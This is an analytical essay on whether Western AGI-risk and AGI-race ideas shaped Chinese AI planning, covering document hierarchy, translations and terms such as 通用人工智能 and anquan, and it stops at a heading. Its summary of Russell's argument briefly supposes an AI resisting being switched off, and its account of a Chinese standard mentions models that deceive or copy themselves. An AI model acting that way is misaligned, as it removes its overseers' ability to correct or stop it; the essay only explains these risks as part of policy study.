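# Whether Western ideas about AGI risk and an AGI race entered Chinese AI planning and strategic writing

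## The ideas being traced and how Chinese policy documents rank

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Western researchers, and later the heads of Western AI companies, have argued that AGI may arrive soon, escape human control, and give lasting power to whoever builds it first. China, the main rival of the United States in developing AI, adopted a national strategy in July 2017, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and has since issued rules, standards and further plans. Analysts disagree about how much the Western ideas influenced this policy. Domestic aims, such as industrial upgrading and the Communist Party's wish to control information, might have led to much of it anyway.

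Publicizing AGI's strategic importance might prompt a rival state to pursue it, or instead to take the danger seriously.

The more worrying possibility is an example of what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called an "attention hazard". Drawing attention to a powerful idea can raise risk even when the idea is already public, because it shows an adversary with countless options where to look. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also backfire by persuading the adversary that it is valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to China, arguing that the country is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

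### The Western ideas

Researchers popularized the term AGI in the 2000s, and two companies, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, later made building AGI their goal. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. The best-known account of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought this would serve humanity only if the first such machine were docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

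Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained how this could happen: a machine that pursues a badly specified objective has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the objective once it is off. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that loss of control could emerge in as little as a few years (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). The worst outcomes are classed as existential risks, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future.

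The AGI race is the idea that states compete to build AGI first because the winner would gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Bostrom's 2014 book supplied the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", and company leaders and officials later applied the idea to particular countries. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching AGI before authoritarian ones. In 2024 a US congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

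The idea of an AGI race is narrower than rivalry in technology, because two governments can compete over chips, exports and weapons for decades without either believing there is a finishing line. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger forms of the race narrative, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

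### Word, belief and effect

People arguing about China and AGI often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a word appears in a text, that officials believe the idea behind it, and that the idea changes spending or rules.

Words are the easiest to check. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, uses how often a term appears in state newspapers as a rough proxy for the Party's interest in a subject. The proxy can mislead, though. China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms govern one of the most common uses of AI but never mention "artificial intelligence". Technology companies also nudged regulators into writing "deep synthesis" instead of the more ominous "deepfakes".

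Belief is harder to establish, because Chinese experts speak within limits. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, says that savvy people avoid contradicting Party guidelines and some repeat a message on instruction, but that experts have considerable room to speak their minds where the leadership has not settled its view. The essay also rejects the suspicion that Chinese talk of AI risk is a show for foreigners, since most of the statements it collects come from Chinese platforms, many from speeches to Chinese audiences. This is a good argument that the statements are not meant to deceive foreigners, but a weaker one that the speakers believe them, because some may simply want a place among the world's farsighted scientists.

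Even sincere belief in AGI risk may change little. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but the academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body, called for attention to the development of general AI (通用人工智能), a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that within weeks the Beijing city government published plans to pool computing power and training data for developers of large models. Neither the Politburo's use of the phrase nor its effect on city policy settles whether the Politburo had human-level machines in mind.

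These tests must be applied separately to AGI as a goal, loss of control as a danger, and the AGI race. A ministry can fund general AI to raise factory output without thinking about a race, and a standards committee can warn about self-copying software even if nobody in government wants AGI.

| Idea | Word | Belief | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI as a goal | A plan names general AI in a context that can only mean human-level ability | Officials repeat that aim to domestic audiences and reason from it | Money goes to AGI research that ordinary industrial policy would not have funded |
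| Loss of control as a danger | A text applies *shikong* to AI systems themselves, not to rumours or data | Officials treat it as distinct from censorship, fraud and job loss | Developers must test for it or keep the means to shut a system down |
| AGI race between states | A text describes a decisive and lasting prize for the first country | Leaders plan around a finishing line | Resources move from spreading AI through the economy to reaching AGI first |

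A pass in the last column still leaves the cause open. A subsidy for large models may serve industrial policy and nothing else.

### How Chinese texts rank

Most Chinese texts that bind the leadership are written by many people and in general terms, while the texts that discuss AGI at length usually commit only their authors.

The highest-ranking documents are the five-year plans and the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years. CSIS, a Washington think tank that publishes translations of Chinese documents, describes the Congress report as arguably the most authoritative document in the system. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes how the proposal for the fifteenth five-year plan was prepared in 2025. In July the Politburo put the proposal on the agenda of the Central Committee, the larger Party body below the Politburo. In September the Politburo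 heard a report on opinions gathered inside and outside the Party and decided to forward a revised draft. The national legislature approves the full plan afterwards.

The writers of such documents stay anonymous. In *Ghostwriters of Reform*, Zhao looks back on four decades among them as a specialist in rural policy. When a new phrase survives this process, that is good evidence that the leadership accepts it. The change may be small. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* explains that even many Chinese communists miss shifts of wording, so Party experts publish guides in the following months. The finished text does not show who proposed a phrase or whether that person had read Bostrom.

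The State Council, roughly the equivalent of the US cabinet, issues national plans and "opinions". It issued the 2017 plan, and the Ministry of Science and Technology played a large part in it, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). In August 2025 it released the policy document for AI+, the programme for spreading AI through industry, services and government. Science and Technology Daily summarized the programme as embedding AI in every sector of the economy and society. These documents tell ministries and provinces what the central government wants from them, but they list many aims at once, and listing an aim does not prove that it was funded.

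The Politburo outranks the State Council, but outsiders see its work mainly through readouts, the short official summaries that Party staff prepare and state media publish after closed meetings. The Politburo usually meets monthly to discuss policy and make decisions. It also holds study sessions, at which an expert lectures and then Xi Jinping, the Party leader, speaks. *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) dates the regular sessions to 2002. Meetings and study sessions are easy to confuse because both can fall on the same day. On 25 April 2025, the Politburo met to discuss the economy, a few weeks after new American tariffs, and also held a study session on AI, at which Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured.

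A meeting readout is evidence of an agreed position. A study session can signal which issues senior leaders consider important, as CSIS notes, and Xi's speech gives lower officials direction. An invitation to lecture does not prove that the leaders share the lecturer's opinions.

Ministries and agencies write the binding detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, was the main author of the first wave of AI rules, from 2021 to 2023. It drafted them, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries, and then brought those ministries in as co-signatories. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, for example, co-signed the 2022 rules on deep synthesis. A notice, by contrast, mostly guides officials and businesses in carrying out instructions from above, as CSIS explains. Binding rules are the best evidence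 of effect because companies must obey them, but they are poor evidence of what Xi thinks. They also reflect the agency that drafts them, since one that exists to control content will naturally look for content risks in AI.

Technical standards come from committees of specialists, who typically work for companies, universities and government institutes. A committee called TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its 2024 security requirements for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin excerpt, include a warning to treat with caution any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The warning recognizably uses the vocabulary of loss of control, but it is less specific than the censorship rules, which require a provider to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. We can infer from a standard that specialists close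 to government took an idea seriously enough to write it down, but not that the Politburo did.

Articles in Party newspapers are also ranked by authority. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, published in the US National Defense University's China Strategic Perspectives series, Paul Godwin and Alice Miller reconstructed this ranking from foreign-policy crises. Only *People's Daily* represents the Central Committee, and only in certain formats, listed here from most to least authoritative: the very rare "editorial department article", the editorial and the "commentator article". Pieces under bylines such as "observer" have some authority but do not clearly represent the paper, and ordinary signed articles do not represent the leadership.

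Godwin and Miller built this scheme to detect threats of war, so it may fit essays on AI only loosely, but its main lesson still applies. An alarming signed article about AGI shows only that editors were willing to print its argument. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, should be read with the same care because it carries both speeches by Xi and essays by scholars. *Global Times*, a tabloid that foreign media often quote, is at the bottom of the official hierarchy, as the student journal Novasia points out.

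Think-tank papers and individual scholars have the least authority, though some are close to the drafting of rules. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for example, is under the industry ministry, and its analysts have worked closely with the Cyberspace Administration on AI governance, so its papers can be early signs of a rule.

A statement by an individual professor has a different standing from a policy document. Wasil and Durgin quote Peking University scientists who wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. They found such statements by searching for the Chinese terms for general AI, existential risk and alignment, and kept passages that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security. This kind of search can prove that the idea is present in China but not how common it is, and Wasil and Durgin describe their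 method as subjective. Scholars may also have a commercial interest. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who warned early about the dangers of unreliable AI, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

### The "world of ideas"

Scholars and think tanks matter more than their rank suggests because their proposals can become AI rules. Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. First, an event creates a problem, as ChatGPT did in late 2022. Second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology define what sort of problem it is. Third, scholars, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions in the "world of ideas". Fourth, the bureaucracy turns the surviving proposals into rules. Proposals can also move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found that debate and bureaucratic drafting had shaped AI rules the most, while Xi set the direction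 and left the details to others.

One case in the rules on recommendation algorithms passes every test. In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on research by Chinese sociologists, described how algorithms endangered food-delivery workers by setting their routes and delivery times. Public anger followed, and within a year regulators had written protections for these workers into the draft rules.

Foreign ideas enter at the same point. Sheehan found Chinese academics, companies and even state media digesting American debates on subjects as different as New York City's algorithmic transparency requirements and a BuzzFeed deepfake video. Chinese policy analysts had also hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act before China wrote its own rules, and China went ahead without it only because the Act was slow. A Western argument about AGI could therefore end up in a Chinese regulation even if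 no senior leader had read the argument.

These cases concern online content and working conditions, where debate was unusually lively and ministries had few entrenched interests. A national project to build AGI would probably fall to other bodies, such as the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023 to oversee policy in those fields. Public debate also narrows as a subject becomes politically sensitive, and Sheehan gives Taiwan as the extreme case. A belief among leaders that AGI will decide the balance of power would therefore be harder to trace through published arguments than a worry about unsafe software.

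## Western texts in Chinese translation and the terms that change in translation

Two of the best-known Western books on AGI were on sale in Chinese before China's 2017 national AI plan. In 2011, China Machine Press published Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which forecasts human-level AI by 2029. CITIC Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, less than a year after the English original. Three other Western books came out in Chinese only after the plan: Russell's *Human Compatible*; *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book on a future with superintelligent machines; and *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

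| Work | Original | Chinese edition |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 2005 | 《奇点临近》, China Machine Press, 2011 |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 《超级智能》, CITIC Press, 2015 |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | 《生命3.0》, Zhejiang Education Publishing House, 2018 |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | 《AI新生》, CITIC Press, 2020 |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | 《危崖》, CITIC Press, 2021 |

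The drafters of the 2017 plan could therefore have read Kurzweil and Bostrom in Chinese, though there is no evidence that they did. Many Chinese researchers also read English, so ideas could have reached them before they were translated. *Topology of "China AI"* describes an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies who debates on LessWrong, the English-language forum where many arguments about AI risk first circulated.

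Chinese publishing houses belong to the state, so a Chinese edition shows that the authorities tolerated a book, but not that they agreed with it or that Chinese readers had asked for it. According to *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, people connected with effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk a high priority, helped support the translations of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*. Those two editions therefore partly reflect advocates' efforts to spread the ideas.

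Some commentators have looked for evidence of Western influence in the books on Xi Jinping's shelves. When Chinese television broadcast Xi's New Year address on 31 December 2017, viewers and journalists spotted two books on AI behind him, Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, which CITIC Press had published in Chinese that year, and Brett King's *Augmented*. This is weak evidence, because staff may have arranged the shelves, outsiders don't know whether Xi read either book, and the State Council had issued its AI plan five months before the broadcast. The books are also unlikely sources for ideas about AGI risk or an AGI race. Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, argues that a single algorithm could learn anything from data, a goal close to AGI, but he dismisses the fear that machines will take over. King writes about technology in banking, health care and daily life.

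### Essays and forecasts online

Since 2024, Western arguments about AGI have reached Chinese readers much faster, mostly as summaries on social media and news sites. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined more than 60 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four of these works:

- "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI.
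- "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- "AI 2027" (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the United States and China race to superintelligence.
- "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Dario Amodei's essay on the risks of powerful AI.

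"AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 Chinese articles and probably over a million readers. "Situational Awareness" drew 13 articles, some of them published a year later, after Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had reported high returns. "Superintelligence Strategy" drew six. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarized Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and had covered "AI 2027" just as quickly.

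Complete translations were much rarer than summaries. In the first days after "AI 2027" was released, the only full Chinese version found was credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model and had 105 views. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

That omission was typical, as only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four works. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities", and AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027" dropped every event involving China. AI Frontiers attributes these cuts mainly to cautious writers and editors, since the originals remain freely accessible in China and some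 Chinese sources discuss the passages about the country.

A Chinese reader who relied on these summaries would therefore learn that AGI may come soon and may be hard to control, but would often miss the claim that the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. Translations sometimes left out the material on control too. One subtitled podcast about "AI 2027" on the video site Bilibili stopped before the discussions of misalignment and of the race with China. Officials who read the English originals would see the omitted material.

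It is less clear how far the summaries reach into government. The only state-affiliated organizations that picked them up were The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet that carried two of the works, and one state-backed think tank. AI Frontiers suggests that Chinese technology commentators may influence policymakers by the route Sheehan described for earlier AI rules. This is plausible, but the study measured what commentators published and how many people viewed it, which doesn't show whether any officials did.

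### 通用人工智能 in three documents

Chinese writers usually translate AGI as 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", but the first two, 通用, can mean "general", "general-purpose", "universal" or "common". Chinese writers also use the full phrase for "general-purpose AI" in the European Union's AI Act, a legal category that includes the models behind ordinary chatbots.

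The phrase occurs in three national documents that analysts often cite as evidence about China and AGI.

| Document | Chinese wording | Literal gloss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | 要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险 | must attach importance to general AI development, create an innovation ecosystem, attach importance to preventing risks |
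| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | explore general AI development path(s) |

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, China specialists at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, see no real ambiguity in the Chinese phrase. In an interview with Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they trace it to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because people might misread the abbreviation "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They conclude that both countries are talking about the same end goal.

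Their history shows that the different word order in "general artificial intelligence" does not by itself make the term milder than "artificial general intelligence." Some technical writing also fits their account. *从基础智能到通用智能* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generative AI, glosses 通用人工智能 as "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" and discusses its future development separately from today's generative models.

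But by 2023, the meaning of 通用人工智能 had drifted from its inventor's. On 12 April 2023, about two weeks before the Politburo met, the Peking University professor Zhang (2023) complained that 通用人工智能 needed too much computing power and data for independent developers to take part, and urged the state to build a shared platform. The complaint makes sense only if the term referred to large models that already existed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it for ChatGPT and similar technology in *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示*, which advised Guangdong province on how to develop that technology. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, moved from large models to 通用人工智能 within a single sentence in Huanqiu's *夯实人工智能发展底座 激荡科技创新"源头活水"* (2023).

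Chinese scholars have noticed the problem too. The philosopher Yan Hongxiu's *论通用人工智能之"通"*, an essay on what "general" means in the term, distinguishes AI that is not confined to one field from AI that resembles human intelligence. Liu Yongmou's *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* finds that technical writers have not agreed on how to define or measure AGI. The surrounding words, official English versions, later explanations and the projects funded under the term are therefore better guides to what an official document means by it than a dictionary or the term's origin, neither of which can settle the question.

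### The surrounding words

The phrase 通用人工智能 appears once in the Chinese text of the State Council's 2017 plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*. It is in the last of five research topics listed under "big data intelligence theory", in a box on basic theory. The neighbouring topics include decision-making with incomplete information and new methods that combine data with knowledge. The phrase does not appear in the plan's targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030. The 2030 target for theory and technology lists brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence instead.

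English translations differ in how important they make this phrase look. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which many English-speaking analysts use, renders it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". This turns "mathematical" into "data", and a reader searching the English text for AGI would miss the phrase. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) renders the same words as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", but stresses that the plan mentions the subject only once and in passing. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), an analysis by the consultancy Sinolytics, says that AGI is not an official national goal but counts the phrase as the start of growing official interest in it.

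DigiChina's translation of 通用 as "common" is defensible, since the word has that sense elsewhere in the plan. The same box, for example, calls for "common" computing paradigms for swarm intelligence. But there 通用 comes directly before the words for computing paradigms, while in the disputed item it comes before "artificial intelligence". If the drafters had meant common mathematical models for AI, they would probably have used the same word order as in the swarm item and written 人工智能通用数学模型. "General AI" is therefore the more natural reading, though it does not establish how capable the AI was supposed to be.

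The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* offers the boldest reading, arguing that the plan made generalizable intelligence "a core research target and policy horizon". Besides the disputed phrase, it cites a line about AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). In machine learning, however, generalization ordinarily means performing well on data that a system did not see in training, which is an aim for narrow systems too. The article also states later that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能, which weakens its case.

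The opposite case appears in an article whose title denies that the 2017 plan made AGI a goal. A commenter cites it in the discussion of *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a 2026 forum post, and summarizes its argument as a preference for the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The Chinese text supports the title under either translation, because the term appears in a box as a research topic, not as a national goal.

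In a more ambitious line unrelated to 通用, the plan called for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). This line is about people and machines working together, and the listed research topics include a "human in the loop". The State Council's drafters were therefore willing to write about matching or exceeding human intelligence in an official plan, but they were not describing an independent machine.

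The wording of the 2026 Five-Year Plan gives the AGI reading more support. The plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), agents, embodied AI such as robots, and swarm intelligence, and then separately calls for exploring 通用人工智能. It uses a different term, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models, and calls for developing them alongside models for particular industries. If 通用人工智能 meant only today's large models, mentioning it separately would be redundant. "Explore" (探索) would also be an odd verb for a technology that Chinese companies already sell.

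The commitment still sounds stronger in some translations than in others. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy specializing in AI safety, has "exploring pathways towards AGI development", which makes AGI sound like a goal. The forum post has "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which could describe ways of improving a technology that already exists, although its headline says that China has declared AGI development part of the plan. Concordia AI warns that the Chinese term does not necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI" and notes that "exploring pathways" implies no date. The plan is best read as supporting research towards some more general kind of AI without defining it or promising to build it.

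Analysts also sometimes mistake the word 通用 ("general-purpose") in policy documents for a reference to AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry, discussing factories, told its units to coordinate general-purpose large models (通用大模型) with industry-specific ones. The Jamestown Foundation took this as evidence that AGI had been written into industrial strategy, but 通用 here distinguishes general-purpose models from industry-specific ones.

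### Official English, later explanations and money

An official English version can show how state translators understood a term, but it deserves less weight than the surrounding Chinese, because a translator may have copied the usual dictionary equivalent. An institution's English name calls for the same caution. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence puts "general" before "artificial", supposedly the milder word order, yet its assignment is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. Chinese entrepreneurs who want to avoid confusion tend to use the English abbreviation or spell out a definition. Chan points out that Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, used the English letters inside a Chinese sentence when he said "Our destination is AGI". Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive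 abilities.

The April 2023 Politburo readout has no such definition, and its single sentence fits either reading. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the dispute in spring 2025 as a debate between a "believer" and a "skeptic". The believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI in the months after ChatGPT's release, so the leaders must at least have discussed human-level machines. The skeptic thinks the same timing suggests that the leaders mostly had large language models in mind.

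The skeptic's main evidence is an article that *People's Daily* published a couple of months later, 重视通用人工智能发展 ("Focusing on General AI Development"). Party media in China often explain important announcements after they are made. The article contrasted specialized AI (专用人工智能), which uses a particular set of algorithms for a particular task, with general AI, which can handle many tasks. It also said that general AI was still at an early stage.

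This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the Western concept of AGI also began as a contrast with narrow AI, so the contrast alone cannot rule AGI out. The passage that Chan quotes goes on to say that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences as a human does. Its example is a system that combines text, images and speech, recalls related experience when it meets a new task, and solves the problem creatively. That is more than a 2023 chatbot could reliably do, but less than a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and the passage does not mention superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. *People's Daily* thus gave a loose definition that covers some of both the ambitious and the modest meaning, rather than replacing the first with the second, as both Chan and ChinaTalk's skeptic suggest. ChinaTalk also describes the article as an op-ed,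 and an op-ed cannot establish what a Politburo statement means.

Spending is better evidence than a definition of how officials understood a term, because it is harder to fake. After the Politburo meeting, the industry ministry made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, together with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk, the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters. Officials who believed they were funding human-level AI would probably have spent more. This is good evidence of how one ministry understood the instruction, but it cannot show what the Politburo meant.

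Beijing's 2023 municipal measures on 通用人工智能 mostly concern computing power, data, large models and applications. Chan translates the term as "General-Purpose AI", and the Jamestown Foundation as "General Artificial Intelligence". Chan reasonably concludes that "AI" and "AGI" are almost interchangeable in such documents. But the measures also call for exploring new paths to 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems, which seems to be a research aim beyond existing models. The city seems to have used one term for both an industry it wanted to support and a longer-term scientific ambition. The 2026 Five-Year Plan uses nearly the same words about exploring paths, so its drafters may have borrowed an established phrase from research policy rather than announced a new national goal.

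### "Strong AI"

The Chinese term 强人工智能, "strong AI", has a similar problem, which began in English. The American philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Later writers, including Kurzweil, used it for machines with at least human-level intelligence. A Chinese author may mean either of these, or just AI that can do many different tasks.

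In February 2025 Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, that AI was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". ChinaTalk's believer treats this as evidence of AGI race rhetoric, especially since Gao also called AI a commanding height in competition between great powers. If "strong AI" means AGI, Gao was saying that the transition to AGI had begun, but the term may only mean AI that is no longer limited to one task, which would make the sentence an ordinary description of large models.

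Gao's earlier work supports the AGI reading. In 2021 Gao co-wrote an article on how to contain the dangers of 强人工智能, and the journal's English title uses "Artificial General Intelligence". Gao therefore probably knew the strong sense and had it in mind in 2025. However, a transition can take decades, and the word doesn't indicate how long Gao expected this one to last.

Searching for the term can also mislead, because Chinese is written without spaces. The characters 强人工智能 ("strong AI") occur more than ten times in the 2017 plan, but always as part of 加强人工智能 ("strengthen AI") or 增强人工智能 ("enhance AI"). A simple keyword count would therefore mistake instructions to strengthen AI training, research and standards for references to strong AI.

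### *Anquan*: safety or security

English speakers who work on AI usually distinguish safety, which concerns harm that a system causes by itself, from security, which concerns attackers or threats to a state. Chinese has one common word for both, *anquan* (安全). Translators have to choose between the two when they put *anquan* into English, and either choice can mislead.

One of the 2025 goals in the State Council's 2017 plan is the ability to assess and control AI *anquan* (人工智能安全评估和管控能力). DigiChina translates the assessment as "security assessment", while the Foundation for Law and International Affairs translates it as "safety assessment" in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). "Security assessment" suggests officials checking software for weaknesses that hackers or foreign states could exploit, while "safety assessment" suggests engineers testing whether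 an AI system is dangerous. The Chinese sentence gives no reason to prefer either translation.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the problem within weeks, in a comment on a LessWrong post by fortyeridania (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. Dai objected that the translators had used "security" throughout the plan's section on supervising AI without considering the context. In a new translation of the section, Dai wrote "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" but kept "security" where the plan refers to national security (国家安全) or cybersecurity (网络安全). Dai used "safety and security" for the wider protection system, which is meant to combine people, technology and organization.

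Dai's version is better English, but it could still mislead Western readers, many of whom associate "AI safety" with research on keeping control of very capable machines. The dangers listed in the section are AI's short-term effect on employment and its long-term effect on social ethics, and it does not describe machines that resist correction. It does call for AI to remain "safe and controllable" (安全可控), but Chinese officials also apply that phrase to computer equipment that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

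Official English translations are more useful for *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", than for general AI. The standards committee TC260 translates the word as "security" in its own name, but when it published a framework on AI risks in 2024, it called the English version the "AI Safety Governance Framework". Its translators, at least, distinguished between two meanings that the Chinese word covers.

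The choice between "safety" and "security" also affects claims about what is new. Concordia AI announces that AI safety has entered a Chinese five-year plan for the first time in 2026, then acknowledges a brief reference in the previous plan to "accelerating AI safety technology innovation". That reference sat between clauses on cybersecurity technology and the cybersecurity industry, so "AI security" would be the more natural translation. With that translation, Concordia AI's claim would hold. The 2026 plan covers the subject in much more detail, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the only specific risks it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

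The 2017 plan contains one phrase that may refer to machines escaping human control, and this reading does not depend on the meaning of *anquan*. The State Council called for international research on 机器人异化, which the English versions translate as "robot alienation". The last two characters literally mean becoming different or abnormal, and in China they usually refer to Marx's theory of alienation. Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots developing values alien to humans, but another participant relayed a suggestion that the phrase meant workers losing their jobs to robots. Dai found few other uses of the expression to compare it with.

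## AlphaGo, the American reports of 2016 and the 2017 national AI plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, four games to one. The match drew enormous attention in China, where people have played Go since the Zhou dynasty. In July 2017 the State Council issued China's first national plan for AI. Many writers connect the two events by calling AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into founding NASA and spending far more on science.

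The comparison implies that a foreign breakthrough shocked China's leaders into making a plan. Readers might also infer that leaders who envied DeepMind's success may have adopted its goal of building AGI. The first claim depends on what Chinese planners were doing before the match, and the second on what they wrote afterwards.

### Planning before AlphaGo

Chinese leaders had relied on science to make the country richer and stronger long before they took an interest in AI. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) dates this policy to Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978 and made science and technology the main means of modernizing agriculture, industry and defence. In 1984 the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a small laboratory for pattern recognition, an early branch of AI. Bequelin argues that talk of an AI "race" obscures this history.

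By 2015 AI was already a popular subject in China. In July of that year 科技日报 (2015), the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reported a wave of discussion about AI and attributed it mainly to Google's and Facebook's results in machine learning. Google had raised the accuracy of its speech recognition from 84% in 2012 to 98% in 2014, and had bought DeepMind for $500 million. Baidu, the largest Chinese search company, had recruited the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng to run its Baidu Brain project. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) found that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

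The government had also started to include AI in its industrial programmes. Made in China 2025, a plan for upgrading manufacturing, came out in May 2015, and the State Council's guideline on Internet Plus, a programme for spreading the internet through the economy, followed in July. Soon after the Lee Sedol match, Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, explained in a policy proposal, *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), that Made in China 2025 gave priority to smart manufacturing, which depends partly on AI, and that the Internet Plus guideline called for faster breakthroughs in core AI technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also opened a centre for brain science and intelligence technology in 2015.

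A more specific plan was nearly finished when AlphaGo won. An interview with Deng in the journal *Science and Technology Review*, *"弱人工智能+"时代来了* (2016), mentions that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other departments were hurrying to finish a three-year plan for "Internet Plus AI". They issued it in May 2016. The interview appeared a few weeks after the match, so it doesn't show when drafting began, but the plan grew out of a guideline from the summer of 2015.

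### The "AI 2.0" study

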